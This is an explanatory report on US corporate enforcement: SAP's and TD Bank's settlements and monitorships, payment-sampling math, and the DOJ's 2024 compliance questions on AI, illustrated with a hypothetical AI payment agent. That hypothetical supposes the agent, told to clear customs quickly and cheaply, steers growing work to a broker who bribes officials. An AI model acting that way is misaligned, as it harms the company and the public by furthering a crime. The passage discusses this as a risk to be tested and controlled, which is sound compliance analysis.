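SAP had 60 days to send prosecutors a plan for reviewing its program, and prosecutors had 30 days to comment. SAP's first report was due within a year and had to describe its tests and their results. Two more reviews had to follow during the three-year term. The reviews include interviews, document inspections and tests of controls at a sample of sites. The reports are confidential unless prosecutors decide that publishing them would help them carry out their duties, or the law requires it.

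As the agreement's term ends, SAP's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that its compliance program is reasonably designed to prevent and detect foreign bribery. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that SAP has disclosed all the evidence and allegations of bribery it had to report. The agreement treats these certifications as statements to the federal government, so an executive who knowingly signed a false one could face prosecution. This matters because executives at SAP's African subsidiaries falsely certified in 2016 and 2017 that the company's financial controls were working.

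Prosecutors decide in their "sole discretion" whether SAP has broken the agreement. SAP would break it by committing a federal felony, giving false information, or failing to cooperate, put the compliance program in place or fully meet any other obligation. Prosecutors must give written notice, and SAP then has 30 days to explain. They can extend the agreement by up to a year, or prosecute using the facts SAP has already admitted. If SAP keeps the terms, prosecutors must ask the court to dismiss the charges within six months after the agreement expires.

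A company can therefore break its agreement without committing a new crime. If a payment agent paid a bribe during the term and no employee knew, prosecutors might be unable to prove bribery but could still argue that the company had failed to put the required controls in place.

### TD Bank and the transactions nobody monitored

The closest precedent for a failure of automated payment oversight is a money laundering case against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run programs against money laundering. Large banks use software that checks transactions against a set of rules, called scenarios, and produces an alert when a transaction matches one. Analysts review the alerts and decide whether to report the transactions to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

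TD Bank's software monitored only about 8 percent of its transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted was true. The unmonitored transactions, some of which were low-risk, numbered 14.6 billion and were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total value. The bank had begun limiting what it monitored as early as 2008, and from about 2011 it left out most checks, transfers between its own accounts and all domestic automated clearinghouse payments, which Americans commonly use to transfer wages and pay bills electronically.

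The scenarios the bank did run were out of date. It added none between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. It also stopped most "threshold testing", in which analysts look at transactions just too small to trigger an alert and check whether any were suspicious. From 2018 through 2022 it tested only one of about 40 scenarios this way.

The bank's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money from person to person, shows that a company can have a control that cannot work. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios written for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But its personal customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the scenarios were effectively useless for Zelle. Executives nevertheless told the bank's federal regulator in 2021 that they were monitoring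 Zelle.

Staff had pointed out many of these gaps. After a risk assessment in 2012, they proposed monitoring clearinghouse payments, but an executive refused. Other employees raised the issue in 2019 and 2020. The main obstacle was that senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose about 26 percent.

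Three money laundering networks moved about $671 million through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who sometimes deposited more than a million dollars in cash in a single day and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep his transactions going. In 2020, internal reports repeatedly listed accounts linked to Sze among the biggest outliers. Only one executive received the reports, and she did not read them carefully because she thought colleagues were getting them too. Five other employees helped another network send $39 million to Colombia, often for a fee. The bank did not discover their role until police arrested one of them in October 2023.

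The bank's failure therefore had both human and technical causes. Better software would have caught more, but Sze's activity had already appeared in reports, and branch managers had complained about it in emails. The Justice Department noted that parts of the program "appeared adequate on paper", a problem Krawiec and other critics of compliance credit had described.

### TD Bank's punishment

In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and its US parent company also pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) gives the bank a culpability score of 10, high enough for the largest fine multipliers. The bank received five of those points because senior people took part in the offense or tolerated it.

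The guideline range was $300 million to $600 million, but the parties treated $500,000 as the maximum fine on the bank's single count. Most of the money came from the parent, which agreed to a $1.43 billion penalty. Prosecutors used a rarely applied provision that allows a fine for each day without an adequate program, and counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. The bank also forfeited $452 million. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion civil penalty and its own four-year monitor.

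TD Bank got a 20 percent discount for cooperation, half of what SAP got for cooperation and remediation. Prosecutors said they limited the discount partly because the bank had not told them about the gap in its monitoring, which people inside the bank knew about. A company with a payment agent could make the same mistake by handing over the agent's logs without mentioning which payments the software never checked.

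The bank's compliance attachment is much more detailed than SAP's about automated controls. The bank must:

- regularly review which transactions its software covers and which it leaves out;
- test the thresholds that trigger alerts;
- write new scenarios for new products;
- have enough staff to deal with the alerts;
- have someone independent test the software's settings;
- put temporary controls in place when a test goes badly, until it has found and fixed the cause.

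It must also have controls to stop employees from taking bribes, kickbacks or gifts in return for helping customers. These terms could apply to a payment agent with little rewriting, whereas SAP's terms on third parties cover what the software should look for.

Prosecutors also pursued individuals. In July 2026, two former mid-level TD Bank employees received prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through the bank (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*).

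### A monitor's work from start to finish

The bank also had to hire a monitor for three years. It proposes and ranks three candidates, and prosecutors choose one or ask for more names. Candidates must not have worked for the bank in the previous two years or have any interest in it. The bank may not discuss a job with the monitor during the monitorship or hire the monitor for three years afterward. These rules reduce the monitor's temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, though the bank still pays the monitor and draws up the first list. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page lists a new memorandum on selecting monitors, which the Criminal Division issued in May 2025.

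The U.S. Department of Justice set these deadlines:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Monitor submits first work plan | 60 days after being hired |
| First review begins | 120 days after being hired |
| First report | 150 days after the review begins |
| Bank carries out first recommendations | 150 days after receiving the report |
| Second review begins | 180 days after the first report |
| Second report | 120 days after the review begins |
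| Third review begins | 150 days after the second report |
| Third report | 120 days after the review begins |
| Final certification | 30 days before the monitor's term ends |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the third report would arrive about two years and four months after the monitor started. The schedule leaves little time to see whether a change works. The bank has 150 days after the first report to carry out its recommendations, and the second review must start within 180 days of that report, so the monitor might be testing a control that is only a month old.

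The work plan lists what the monitor will do and which documents the bank must supply. The monitor then inspects records, interviews staff, observes procedures such as transaction monitoring, and tests the program. The bank must give full access to relevant information and employees, except where legal privilege or other legal limits apply. The monitor is supposed to focus on the biggest risks and does not have to review every business line or reinvestigate the original crime.

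The monitor may also rely on the bank's own audits, samples and tests if they seem reliable. TD Bank's internal auditors had found many of the problems. They reported in 2018 that a list of high-risk countries was out of date, and in 2020 that the bank had no proper process for adding scenarios. A year later, management still had not resolved the 2020 problems. A monitor could learn a lot from the auditors' work and press the bank to act on it.

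The bank must adopt the monitor's recommendations unless it objects that one is, for example, illegal, impractical or too expensive. It must then propose another way to achieve the same goal. If the bank and the monitor cannot agree, they consult prosecutors, and the bank need not carry out the disputed recommendation while prosecutors decide. The monitor must immediately report likely new misconduct, including signs that real-time monitoring may be ineffective. If senior managers are involved, the monitor may go to prosecutors without telling the bank.

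After the third review, the monitor must certify whether the program is reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations. If it isn't, prosecutors can extend the monitorship or declare a breach. On December 3, 2026, more than two years after its plea, TD Bank was still working on its anti-money-laundering improvements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

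### What a sample of payments can reveal

Monitors and companies usually can't examine every payment by hand, so they take samples. Random samples measure common errors well, such as missing invoices, but often miss bribes when there are only a few.

Suppose the equipment maker's payment agent makes 60,000 payments a year, including the twelve to the corrupt customs broker. A monitor who picks 300 payments at random has only about a 6 percent chance of picking any of the twelve, and would need to pick more than 13,000 to have a 95 percent chance. If all 300 were clean, that would support only the claim that fewer than about 1 percent of the year's payments, or 600, are corrupt.

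A sample based on risk is much more likely to include one of the twelve. If 240 of the payments went to customs brokers abroad, a random sample of 60 of those would include at least one of the twelve about 97 percent of the time. This is a good argument for the risk-based approach in the TD Bank agreement. But the approach works only if the monitor knows which payments are risky, and it would fail if the company had recorded the broker's fees as ordinary freight.

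The monitor also has to recognize a bribe when reviewing one. Someone who pulled the Johannesburg payment from SAP's files would have found a signed agreement and a ledger entry for a sales commission. The evidence that it was a bribe was in the employee's messages and in the intermediary's bank records, which showed the money leaving three days later. A right to audit the intermediary's books could have helped more than a larger sample of SAP's own payments. A reviewer who looks at payments one at a time can also miss a pattern, such as twelve identical invoices for $40,000.

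A sample taken only from alerts also leaves out every transaction the software did not check, which at TD Bank was 92 percent of them. Such a sample could have shown whether the bank's analysts handled alerts properly. To find the unchecked transactions, a monitor would have had to compare the list of everything the bank processed with the list of what the software checked. That comparison is simple and doesn't require judging whether any transaction is suspicious.

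### Whether settlements prevent repeat offenses

SAP and TD Bank had both settled with US authorities before. In 2016 SAP resolved an SEC case over alleged bribery in Panama. That same year, its South African employees were paying bribes, and the Indonesian scheme continued until 2018. In 2021 SAP also signed a non-prosecution agreement over export violations it had reported itself. In that agreement, it promised to keep improving its compliance program.

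TD Bank paid $37.5 million in 2013 after failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. At the time, FinCEN's director criticized the bank's poor staffing and training. The period covered by the bank's guilty plea began about three months later.

These histories show that a penalty and a promise to improve may not be enough, particularly when the company does not pay for the improvements. They can't show how often settlements fail, because they leave out companies that reformed after their first settlement.

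Comparing companies that had monitors with companies that didn't would not settle the question either. Prosecutors consider the state of a company's compliance program when they decide whether it needs a monitor, so monitored companies probably start out with weaker ones. A monitor may also uncover offenses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would make monitored companies appear to offend more even if they were improving. A fair test would compare companies with similar offenses and programs, and measure both whether their controls improved and whether prosecutors charged them again. Researchers would need the companies' compliance reports for this, and agreements like SAP's keep those reports confidential.

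## 2024: the Justice Department adds questions about AI

The Justice Department's questions about AI grew out of two speeches by Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, the Department's second-ranking official. In one, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, given at the University of Oxford in February 2024, she compared AI to a gun. US courts have long punished crimes more severely when the offender used a firearm. Monaco promised that prosecutors would also seek stiffer sentences when the misuse of AI made an offense significantly more dangerous. If the sentencing rules did not allow this, she said, the Department would ask for changes.

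In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Keynote Remarks*, a speech to white-collar lawyers in San Francisco that March, Monaco said the promise also applied to companies. It covered cases in which someone deliberately misused AI to make a white-collar crime significantly more serious. In the speech, she also ordered the Criminal Division to add the risks of AI and other disruptive technologies to the Evaluation.

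For companies with payment agents, the order probably matters more than the threat. After the Oxford speech, the law firm Willkie found it unclear whether Monaco's remarks would change charging or sentencing. The fine formula adds no points for using AI, so prosecutors seeking a harsher penalty would most simply ask for a fine near the top of a company's range. If the equipment maker did not cooperate, its range would be $40 million to $80 million before applying any statutory maximum. But Monaco limited the threat to deliberate misuse, and nobody set up the equipment maker's payment agent to bribe officials. An executive who told a payment agent to bribe whichever officials it needed to would fit that description much better.

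### What changed in September 2024

Nicole Argentieri, who led the Criminal Division, announced the revised Evaluation on September 23, 2024. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* describes additions in three main areas: new technology, whistleblower protection, and compliance programs' access to data. Argentieri said prosecutors would consider whether a company was vulnerable to crimes that AI makes possible, such as schemes with fake approvals and documents. The Evaluation itself does not include that example, but it is relevant to the equipment maker because a corrupt customs broker could use AI to invent records of work that the payment agent would accept.

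Most of the new text on AI is in one paragraph of eleven questions, headed "Management of Emerging Risks". The Department of Justice also added questions elsewhere about testing AI, updating policies for new technologies and measuring how well analytics models work.

Much of the rest of the guidance dates from earlier versions, including the questions about payment approvals, the funding of misconduct and compliance staff's basic access to data. The changes to the sections on third parties, policies and training were smaller refinements, according to Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

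The revision also removed some useful wording. In the March 2023 version, the Department of Justice asked whether a company spent too much time policing low-risk areas instead of high-risk ones, such as "questionable payments to third-party consultants". Prosecutors now ask only whether the company applies greater scrutiny to greater risks. The principle is the same, but the old wording nearly described the equipment maker's customs broker, and a compliance officer could have quoted it when asking for a larger budget.

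### Which payment software counts as AI

The Evaluation takes its definition of AI from a March 2024 memorandum by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The definition covers systems that learn from data, and systems that handle changing and unpredictable situations with little human oversight. It also covers an "intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning, making decisions and acting. A system can qualify however simple it is, and whether or not a person oversees it.

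The definition leaves out "robotic process automation" and other software that follows only rules written by people. If the equipment maker's software paid every invoice under $50,000 that matched a purchase order, it would not count as AI. Software that used a language model to read the invoices and decide which ones to pay would count as AI, even if the $50,000 limit was an ordinary rule.

Whether software meets the definition of AI has limited effect, because many of the questions cover new technologies in general, and the older questions about controls apply to any payment system. For example, TD Bank's rule-based monitoring software would probably fall outside the definition, but that would not have made its failures less serious.

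### How the equipment maker could answer

The Department has not published model answers, so the examples below are inferences from the wording of the questions. Six of the subjects are fairly straightforward to apply to the payment agent:

| Subject | Good evidence | Bad evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before the agent began paying customs brokers abroad, staff worked out how it might pay a bribe and added controls. | Staff assessed the agent when it paid only US office suppliers, and nobody looked again. |
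| Intended purposes | The agent can pay only approved suppliers, and only with a purchase order and proof of the work. It cannot change bank details. | The only restriction is the $50,000 limit. |
| Misuse by insiders | Two people must approve any change to the agent's instructions. Its queries go to someone who did not choose the supplier. | The buyer who chose the broker answers the agent's queries about the broker's invoices. |
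| Accountability | A named manager is responsible for what the agent pays, and the company has disciplined managers who ignored warnings. | Purchasing thinks that IT is responsible for the agent, and IT thinks that purchasing is. |
| Training | Staff practice on invoices with signs of bribery, and the company records what they miss. | Staff watched a video on how to get invoices paid faster. |
| Access to data | Compliance staff can search all payments, along with the invoices, supplier files and agent's logs. | The software supplier holds the logs and deletes them after 30 days. |

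Prosecutors also ask questions that are harder to answer, such as how the company is curbing "potential negative or unintended consequences" of its technology. A payment agent could cause these while pursuing a sensible goal. Suppose the equipment maker's agent can choose among brokers and is instructed to get shipments through customs quickly and cheaply. A broker who bribes officials may be the fastest and may also save the company duty, so the agent could send that broker more and more work. Regular checks on why one broker gets better results than the others would be good evidence that the company is managing this risk. Reports that show only speed and cost would be bad evidence, because the bribes would improve both.

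Prosecutors also ask what controls the company has to monitor its AI and ensure that it is trustworthy, reliable and used lawfully. The Department does not define trustworthiness, but it lists the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023, as a resource. The equipment maker could test a copy of its payment agent on a mix of ordinary invoices and invoices with signs of bribery, and record which ones the agent would have paid. It could repeat the test whenever someone changed the model or its instructions. A supplier's certificate or a single test before launch would be much weaker evidence, since an update could change how the agent treats the same invoice.

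The hardest question to interpret is "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" It could mean that the company should compare the agent with the people who used to do the job, or that it should say whose decisions count as the right answers in a test. The equipment maker could cover both meanings by having experienced investigators decide which of several hundred past invoices were suspicious, then giving the same invoices to its accounts clerks and the payment agent. If it had never measured the clerks' performance, it might be able to show only that the agent was faster.

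However, the software may need to do better than the clerks. SAP's staff processed a bribe that looked like an ordinary commission, and Albemarle's managers approved suspicious payments themselves. A company that treats its past approvals as the right answers might be testing whether its software approves bribes as readily as its employees did. Software can also do more damage than people who make mistakes at the same rate. Clerks differ, so one of them might query the broker's third invoice, whereas a payment agent that misjudges the first invoice may well misjudge all twelve.

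Prosecutors then ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that are inconsistent with the company's values. If the broker sends a $40,000 invoice each month, the company will have paid $80,000 if it notices after two months, or $480,000 if it waits for an annual audit. The equipment maker could show when earlier alerts appeared, when someone read them and when the payments stopped. Its answer would be worse if managers could stop the agent from paying one broker only by shutting it down completely, because they would hesitate to do that. The word "values" also makes the question broader than the law. Paying a broker far more than the market rate might be legal but still break the company's own rules.

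### Resources and error rates

Prosecutors now ask whether there is an imbalance between the technology and resources a company uses to pursue business and those it uses to detect and reduce risks. Argentieri went further in her speech and said prosecutors would consider whether companies put "the same resources and technology" into using data for compliance that they use in their business. The published question does not call for equal spending, which would make little sense for most companies.

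An equipment maker that uses AI to make 60,000 payments a year but gives its only compliance officer a spreadsheet would struggle to answer the department's questions. It would have a better answer if it had software that checks every payment to a customs broker, enough staff to investigate the alerts, and a record of how it decided what was enough. TD Bank would have had a bad answer because it kept its budgets flat.

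Compliance staff might use their own AI model to find payments, offers or terms that look like bribes or kickbacks. The Department of Justice has prosecutors ask how a company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its analytics models. For a model that checks payments, accuracy is the share of all payments it classifies correctly, precision is the share of flagged payments that are really suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious payments it flags.

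The word "or" weakens this question because a company could report accuracy alone. If 12 of 60,000 payments are corrupt, a model that never flags anything is 99.98 percent accurate. A good answer would include recall, the share of invoices with known signs of bribery that the model flagged, and show that staff had time to investigate the false alarms. The number of alerts alone would be a bad answer because it doesn't show how much the model missed.

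Prosecutors also ask how the company manages the quality of its data. This question may be as important as the one about error rates. A model that checks payments to customs brokers will miss the twelve invoices if someone has recorded them as freight.

### What the questions leave out

The definition of AI covers software agents, but the Evaluation has no questions specifically about them or about giving software the authority to spend a company's money. Prosecutors would have to use broader headings, such as governance or intended purposes, to ask who set the payment agent's limits, who can withdraw its authority and which payments need a person's approval. The older question about payment systems does not fit this case well, because it concerns what could have prevented "improper access" to the funds, and the equipment maker's agent had permission to pay all twelve invoices.

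The Department wrote the section on third parties with human intermediaries in mind. Prosecutors ask about an intermediary's reputation and relationships with foreign officials, and whether the company has used training, audits or annual certifications to monitor the relationship. These questions suit the equipment maker's broker but not an AI system that negotiates for the broker, because the system has no personal ties to customs officials and can't meaningfully certify anything.

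Suppose the broker's system and the payment agent agreed on a fee that included a hidden commission. Prosecutors could still ask what work the broker did and whether the price was reasonable, but nothing in the section would lead them to ask what the two systems wrote to each other. The questions on messaging apps might, because they cover the channels that "the company and its employees" use for business and how the company preserves the messages. Those questions came from concern about employees' phones, but a log of messages between two AI systems could be equally good evidence.

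The questions about outsourcing are also useful when the company that supplies the payment agent screens payments for bribery. Prosecutors can ask who oversees the supplier, what information the supplier can see and how the equipment maker has checked the supplier's work. If the equipment maker replied that the supplier handled compliance, it would be admitting that it had not checked that work.

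### Software that sets prices

The Antitrust Division has its own version of the Evaluation for price fixing and similar crimes, which it revised on November 12, 2024. The new version refers to involving compliance staff in deploying AI and covers civil as well as criminal investigations, according to Global Compliance News' *DOJ Antitrust Division updates guidance regarding evaluation of corporate compliance programs* (2024). It also covers algorithmic revenue management software, which companies use to set or recommend prices. Companies should have compliance staff who understand these tools and should be able to detect and correct the tools' pricing decisions, according to Dykema's *Justice Department Issues New Guidance for Antitrust Compliance Programs*. BakerHostetler's *DOJ Antitrust Division Adds to Guidance* describes the changes as consistent with the Criminal Division's revision,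 but they address the more specific danger that competitors may coordinate prices through software. The equipment maker would need to consider this if its payment agent negotiated brokers' fees using the same software and shared data as rival importers.

### Vagueness, hindsight and the lack of a safe harbor

The Evaluation does not specify how good a company's controls have to be. The Department sets no acceptable error rate, testing schedule or level of human review. It says the questions are "neither a checklist nor a formula", because the right program depends on a company's size, industry, locations and other circumstances. That is a good reason not to require the same tests of a small importer as of SAP. A fixed standard would also go out of date quickly, and companies could meet it on paper without preventing much crime, as Krawiec warned.

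The Department could give more guidance without setting a fixed standard, for example by publishing sample answers. Argentieri said that settlements show other companies what earns credit, but none of the several she discussed was about controls on AI.

Hindsight is a more difficult problem. Once prosecutors know that the broker was bribing an official, twelve identical invoices look like an obvious warning, even though they were among 60,000 payments. The Department acknowledges that it is very difficult to judge whether a program was working at the time of an offense. It tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a program was ineffective, and that no program can prevent every crime by employees. These instructions are sensible, but they can't eliminate the effect of hindsight.

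The equipment maker's best protection would be evidence from before the offense, such as dated test results and a written explanation of its spending limits. It should also keep a copy of the AI model and instructions it was using, if its supplier allows that. An expert could then run the broker's invoices through the same system to see whether ordinary testing would have revealed the weakness.

A company that answers the Evaluation's questions well can still be charged, because the document has no safe harbor, a set of conditions that would protect a company from charges. Prosecutors "may" give credit to a risk-based program that failed to prevent an offense, but they don't have to. Britain's defense of "adequate procedures" is also vague, but a British company can ask a jury to apply it, while an American company has to persuade the prosecutors that its program deserves credit.

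Without a safe harbor, companies may be wary of testing. Suppose the equipment maker finds that its agent would pay three in ten suspicious invoices, and keeps using it while engineers work on a fix. If a bribe gets through, the test report could become evidence that the company knew about the weakness. Arlen identified a version of this problem in 1994. The Evaluation reduces it by making a lack of testing count against the company too. Testing is probably still the better choice, especially if the company has people review the riskiest payments until it fixes the agent. But a firm promise of credit for doing both would give companies a stronger reason to test.

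### Whether the 2024 questions still apply

Monaco's promise of tougher sentences may no longer reflect the Department's approach. The Department has archived both speeches with a notice that they may be outdated, and a speech by a former official does not bind current prosecutors.

The Evaluation is probably still in force. Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy, wrote in 2026 that the September 2024 version "continues to guide assessments". According to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide corporate enforcement policy* (2026), the Department adopted a single Corporate Enforcement Policy in March 2026 for all except antitrust cases, replacing the separate policies of its divisions and US Attorneys' offices. That policy sets out what companies gain by reporting their own misconduct, cooperating and fixing problems. The Evaluation has a different purpose, so the new policy probably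 did not replace it.

Prosecutors in the Department's new Fraud Division should follow the Department's broader policies on corporate enforcement, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. It is unclear whether those policies include the Evaluation, which is a Criminal Division document.

The Department of Justice did not mention the Evaluation when it announced the December 2026 memorandum on AI. But the memorandum, as Smalley quotes it, repeats almost word for word the Evaluation's statement that prosecutors may credit a risk-based program even if it fails to prevent misconduct. The Department probably would not have reused that language if it had abandoned the approach behind it.

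## February 2025 to March 2026: fewer monitors and larger rewards for self-reporting

The Evaluation's questions about AI remained in place after the change of administration in January 2025, but companies became less likely to have to answer them. On February 10, 2025, President Trump halted new FCPA cases for 180 days. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ended the pause two months early, on June 9, by issuing new guidelines. According to Segall, Drew and Sawyer (2026), the guidelines aimed to limit "undue burdens on American companies that operate abroad" and to concentrate on conduct that directly undermines US national interests.

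Under the guidelines, prosecutors prioritize bribery that helps drug cartels or other international criminal groups, deprives US companies of a fair chance to compete, or threatens national security. They should also focus on serious misconduct rather than routine business practices or small payments. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) notes that an official at a December 2025 conference did not specify what counted as "routine" or "low-dollar".

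It is hard to predict whether prosecutors would pursue the equipment maker under these guidelines. A $6 million gain is hardly routine, but a dozen payments to a customs broker may not seem to threaten national interests unless some of the money reached a cartel. The company might not know whether any did.

On May 12, 2025, during the pause, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, issued a plan for white-collar cases in general. Corcoran (2025), a defense lawyer, summarizes its themes as focus, fairness and efficiency. Prosecutors must take all reasonable steps to keep investigations short, and Galeotti's office tracks their progress, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)* (2025).

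### When prosecutors still require a monitor

On the same day, Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors to weigh the benefits of a monitor against the expense and the interference with lawful business. They must consider four questions:

1. Could the crime happen again in a way that significantly affects US interests?
2. Can a regulator oversee the company well enough without a monitor?
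3. How good are the company's compliance program and culture when the case is resolved?
4. Has the company tested its controls, and can it keep testing and updating them on its own?

On the third question, Galeotti refers prosecutors to the 2024 version of the Evaluation, so the AI questions can still affect whether a company gets a monitor. The fourth question, whether new controls have been in place long enough to show that they work, is probably the equipment maker's best chance of avoiding a monitor. If the company rewrote its payment agent's instructions a month before settling, it would have little evidence that the new instructions work. A year of monthly tests on suspicious invoices would be much more persuasive.

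The second question helps banks more than equipment makers, because regulators examine banks regularly. It might not have helped TD Bank, since Galeotti says a history of crime under a regulator's supervision can be a reason to appoint a monitor.

Galeotti also limited what monitors can charge. Each agreement must cap the monitor's hourly rates, and the monitor must submit a budget for the whole job with the first work plan. Prosecutors must approve a cost estimate before each review begins. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent the monitor from overreaching. The cost limits could make it harder to examine a payment agent properly, because a monitor might need software engineers as well as lawyers and accountants, and would have to justify hiring them in the budget.

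The Department also released companies early from existing obligations. It ended the monitorship of the commodity trader Glencore and its own agreements with Albemarle, Stericycle, ABB and Honeywell, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026). The journalist Jaclyn Jaeger reported that the Department closed some FCPA investigations with little publicity.

### How many cases and monitors remained

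In 2025 the Justice Department brought seven FCPA actions, two of them against companies, and issued one declination. According to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review*, that was the lowest total since the law firm began counting in 2010.

One of the two companies, the telecommunications business TIGO Guatemala, entered a two-year deferred prosecution agreement in November, according to Parker Poe's *Additional Insight Into Justice Department Priorities* (2026). Prosecutors indicted the other, the voting-technology company Smartmatic. The law firm Pillsbury thinks this was the first FCPA indictment of a company without a settlement since 2010. The insurer Liberty Mutual received the declination.

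The SEC listed no FCPA cases for 2025, the first year without any since 1999, according to Jaeger. It had brought none in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter. This matters for payment agents because an SEC civil case was the main threat to the equipment maker in the version where none of its staff knew about the bribe.

In 2026 the Justice Department resolved at least two more corporate foreign-bribery cases, one with Balt, a French medical device maker, in March and one with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, in July. The main US developments in October concerned individuals, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

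New monitors had become rare before Galeotti's memorandum. The Criminal Division's Fraud Section, which handles FCPA cases, imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One*. Sean Tonolli, a defense lawyer, counts none in the section's 2025 resolutions. These figures exclude TD Bank's monitor because a different section handled that case. The memorandum therefore mostly confirmed an existing trend, although ending a monitorship early was a bigger change.

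Tonolli counts 15 corporate actions by the Fraud Section in 2025, more than in 2024. The section also indicted three companies, which it had not done in 15 years. Foreign bribery, however, was a smaller part of its work.

### Three paths under the March 2026 policy

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice extended the Criminal Division's policy on self-reporting to all its criminal cases against companies, except antitrust cases. The Antitrust Division kept its own policies, including one on leniency. The new Corporate Enforcement Policy has three parts, which A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* describes:

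| Part | Which companies qualify | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those that reported voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem in time, with no aggravating circumstances | A declination |
| II | Those that cooperated fully and fixed the problem, but whose good-faith report fell short of the rules or whose offense had aggravating circumstances | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range |
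| III | All others | Prosecutors choose the type of resolution, its length, whether to require a monitor, and a discount of up to 50 percent |

A company that gets a declination must still give up its gains and compensate any victims. The Criminal Division's May 2025 policy offered companies in Part II a fixed 75 percent discount, so the new range is slightly less generous.

To count as voluntary, a report must reach the Justice Department before the Department knows about the misconduct and before there is an imminent threat of exposure or investigation. The company must also report reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct. Telling only the SEC or another regulator generally doesn't count, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). An equipment maker that treats a payment agent's mistakes as an accounting problem could therefore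 report them only to the SEC and fail to qualify.

The company also must not already have a duty to report the misconduct to the Department. Companies under earlier settlements may therefore find it difficult to qualify for Part I. SAP, for example, had promised to disclose evidence of bribery while its deferred prosecution agreement was in force, so a report during that time would probably not count as voluntary.

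The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, the severity of the harm, and the company's record. According to lawyers at Paul, Weiss, a criminal conviction or settlement counts if it came within the last five years, or at any time if it involved similar misconduct. Prosecutors may still decline to prosecute after weighing these circumstances against the company's self-report, cooperation and corrective measures.

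If a whistleblower reports misconduct both to the company and to the Department, the company can still get a declination, even if the whistleblower reached the Department first. To qualify, the company must report to the Department as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving the whistleblower's internal report. If an accounts clerk reported the equipment maker's broker to a company hotline on March 1, the company would have until June 29 at the latest.

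An alert from the payment agent would probably not start this 120-day clock, because software is not a whistleblower, so the ordinary rule on promptness would apply. The May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* puts the burden of proving promptness on the company. A company that left alerts unread for six months would have to explain why it had not become aware of them sooner.

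Fixing the problem includes finding its root causes, disciplining those responsible, keeping business records and having an effective compliance program. Paul, Weiss says these standards did not change in 2026. The equipment maker would therefore have to work out why its agent paid the broker, which would be difficult if it had deleted the agent's logs or instructions. It could not just blame the software, and would also have to identify the people involved, including any managers who failed to supervise the agent.

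### The equipment maker on each path

If prosecutors treated the equipment maker's bribes as one conspiracy, its fine could not exceed $12 million, twice its gain. The table applies the policy's discounts to the low end of the fine range, or to $12 million if the low end is higher. It uses the version of the example in which the junior buyer is guilty, and it leaves out the $6 million gain, which the company also gives up.

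| What the company does | Penalty without program credit | Penalty with program credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports promptly, with no aggravating circumstances (Part I) | None | None |
| Reports promptly, but has an aggravating circumstance that does not change its fine range (Part II) | $0.5 million to $1 million | $0.5 million to $1 million |
| Reports in good faith after an investigation has begun (Part II) | $3 million to $6 million | $0.5 million to $1 million |
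| Does not report, but cooperates fully and fixes the problem (Part III) | $6 million to $12 million | $1 million to $2 million |
| Does not report or cooperate, and gets no discount (Part III) | $12 million | $12 million |

Program credit is worth a lot to a company that cooperates but did not self-report, though judges have rarely given it. Even with the credit, the equipment maker would owe at least $1 million and could face a deferred prosecution agreement or a guilty plea.

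Early detection is worth more to the company than credit for its compliance program. If the company discovers the bribes and reports them in time, it avoids both the penalty and the charge, even if its original program was too weak to earn that credit. It needs an effective program by the time prosecutors resolve the case, but it can make many of the improvements after discovering the bribes.

A company that catches the payments sooner also has less to give up. If the equipment maker gained $500,000 from each invoice and stopped paying after the second, it would owe $1 million instead of $6 million.

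Albemarle reported late and got 45 percent off its criminal penalty. Under the 2026 policy, the same report would probably fall under Part II, where the discount starts at 50 percent. If Albemarle had reported promptly enough to qualify for Part I, it might have paid no criminal penalty.

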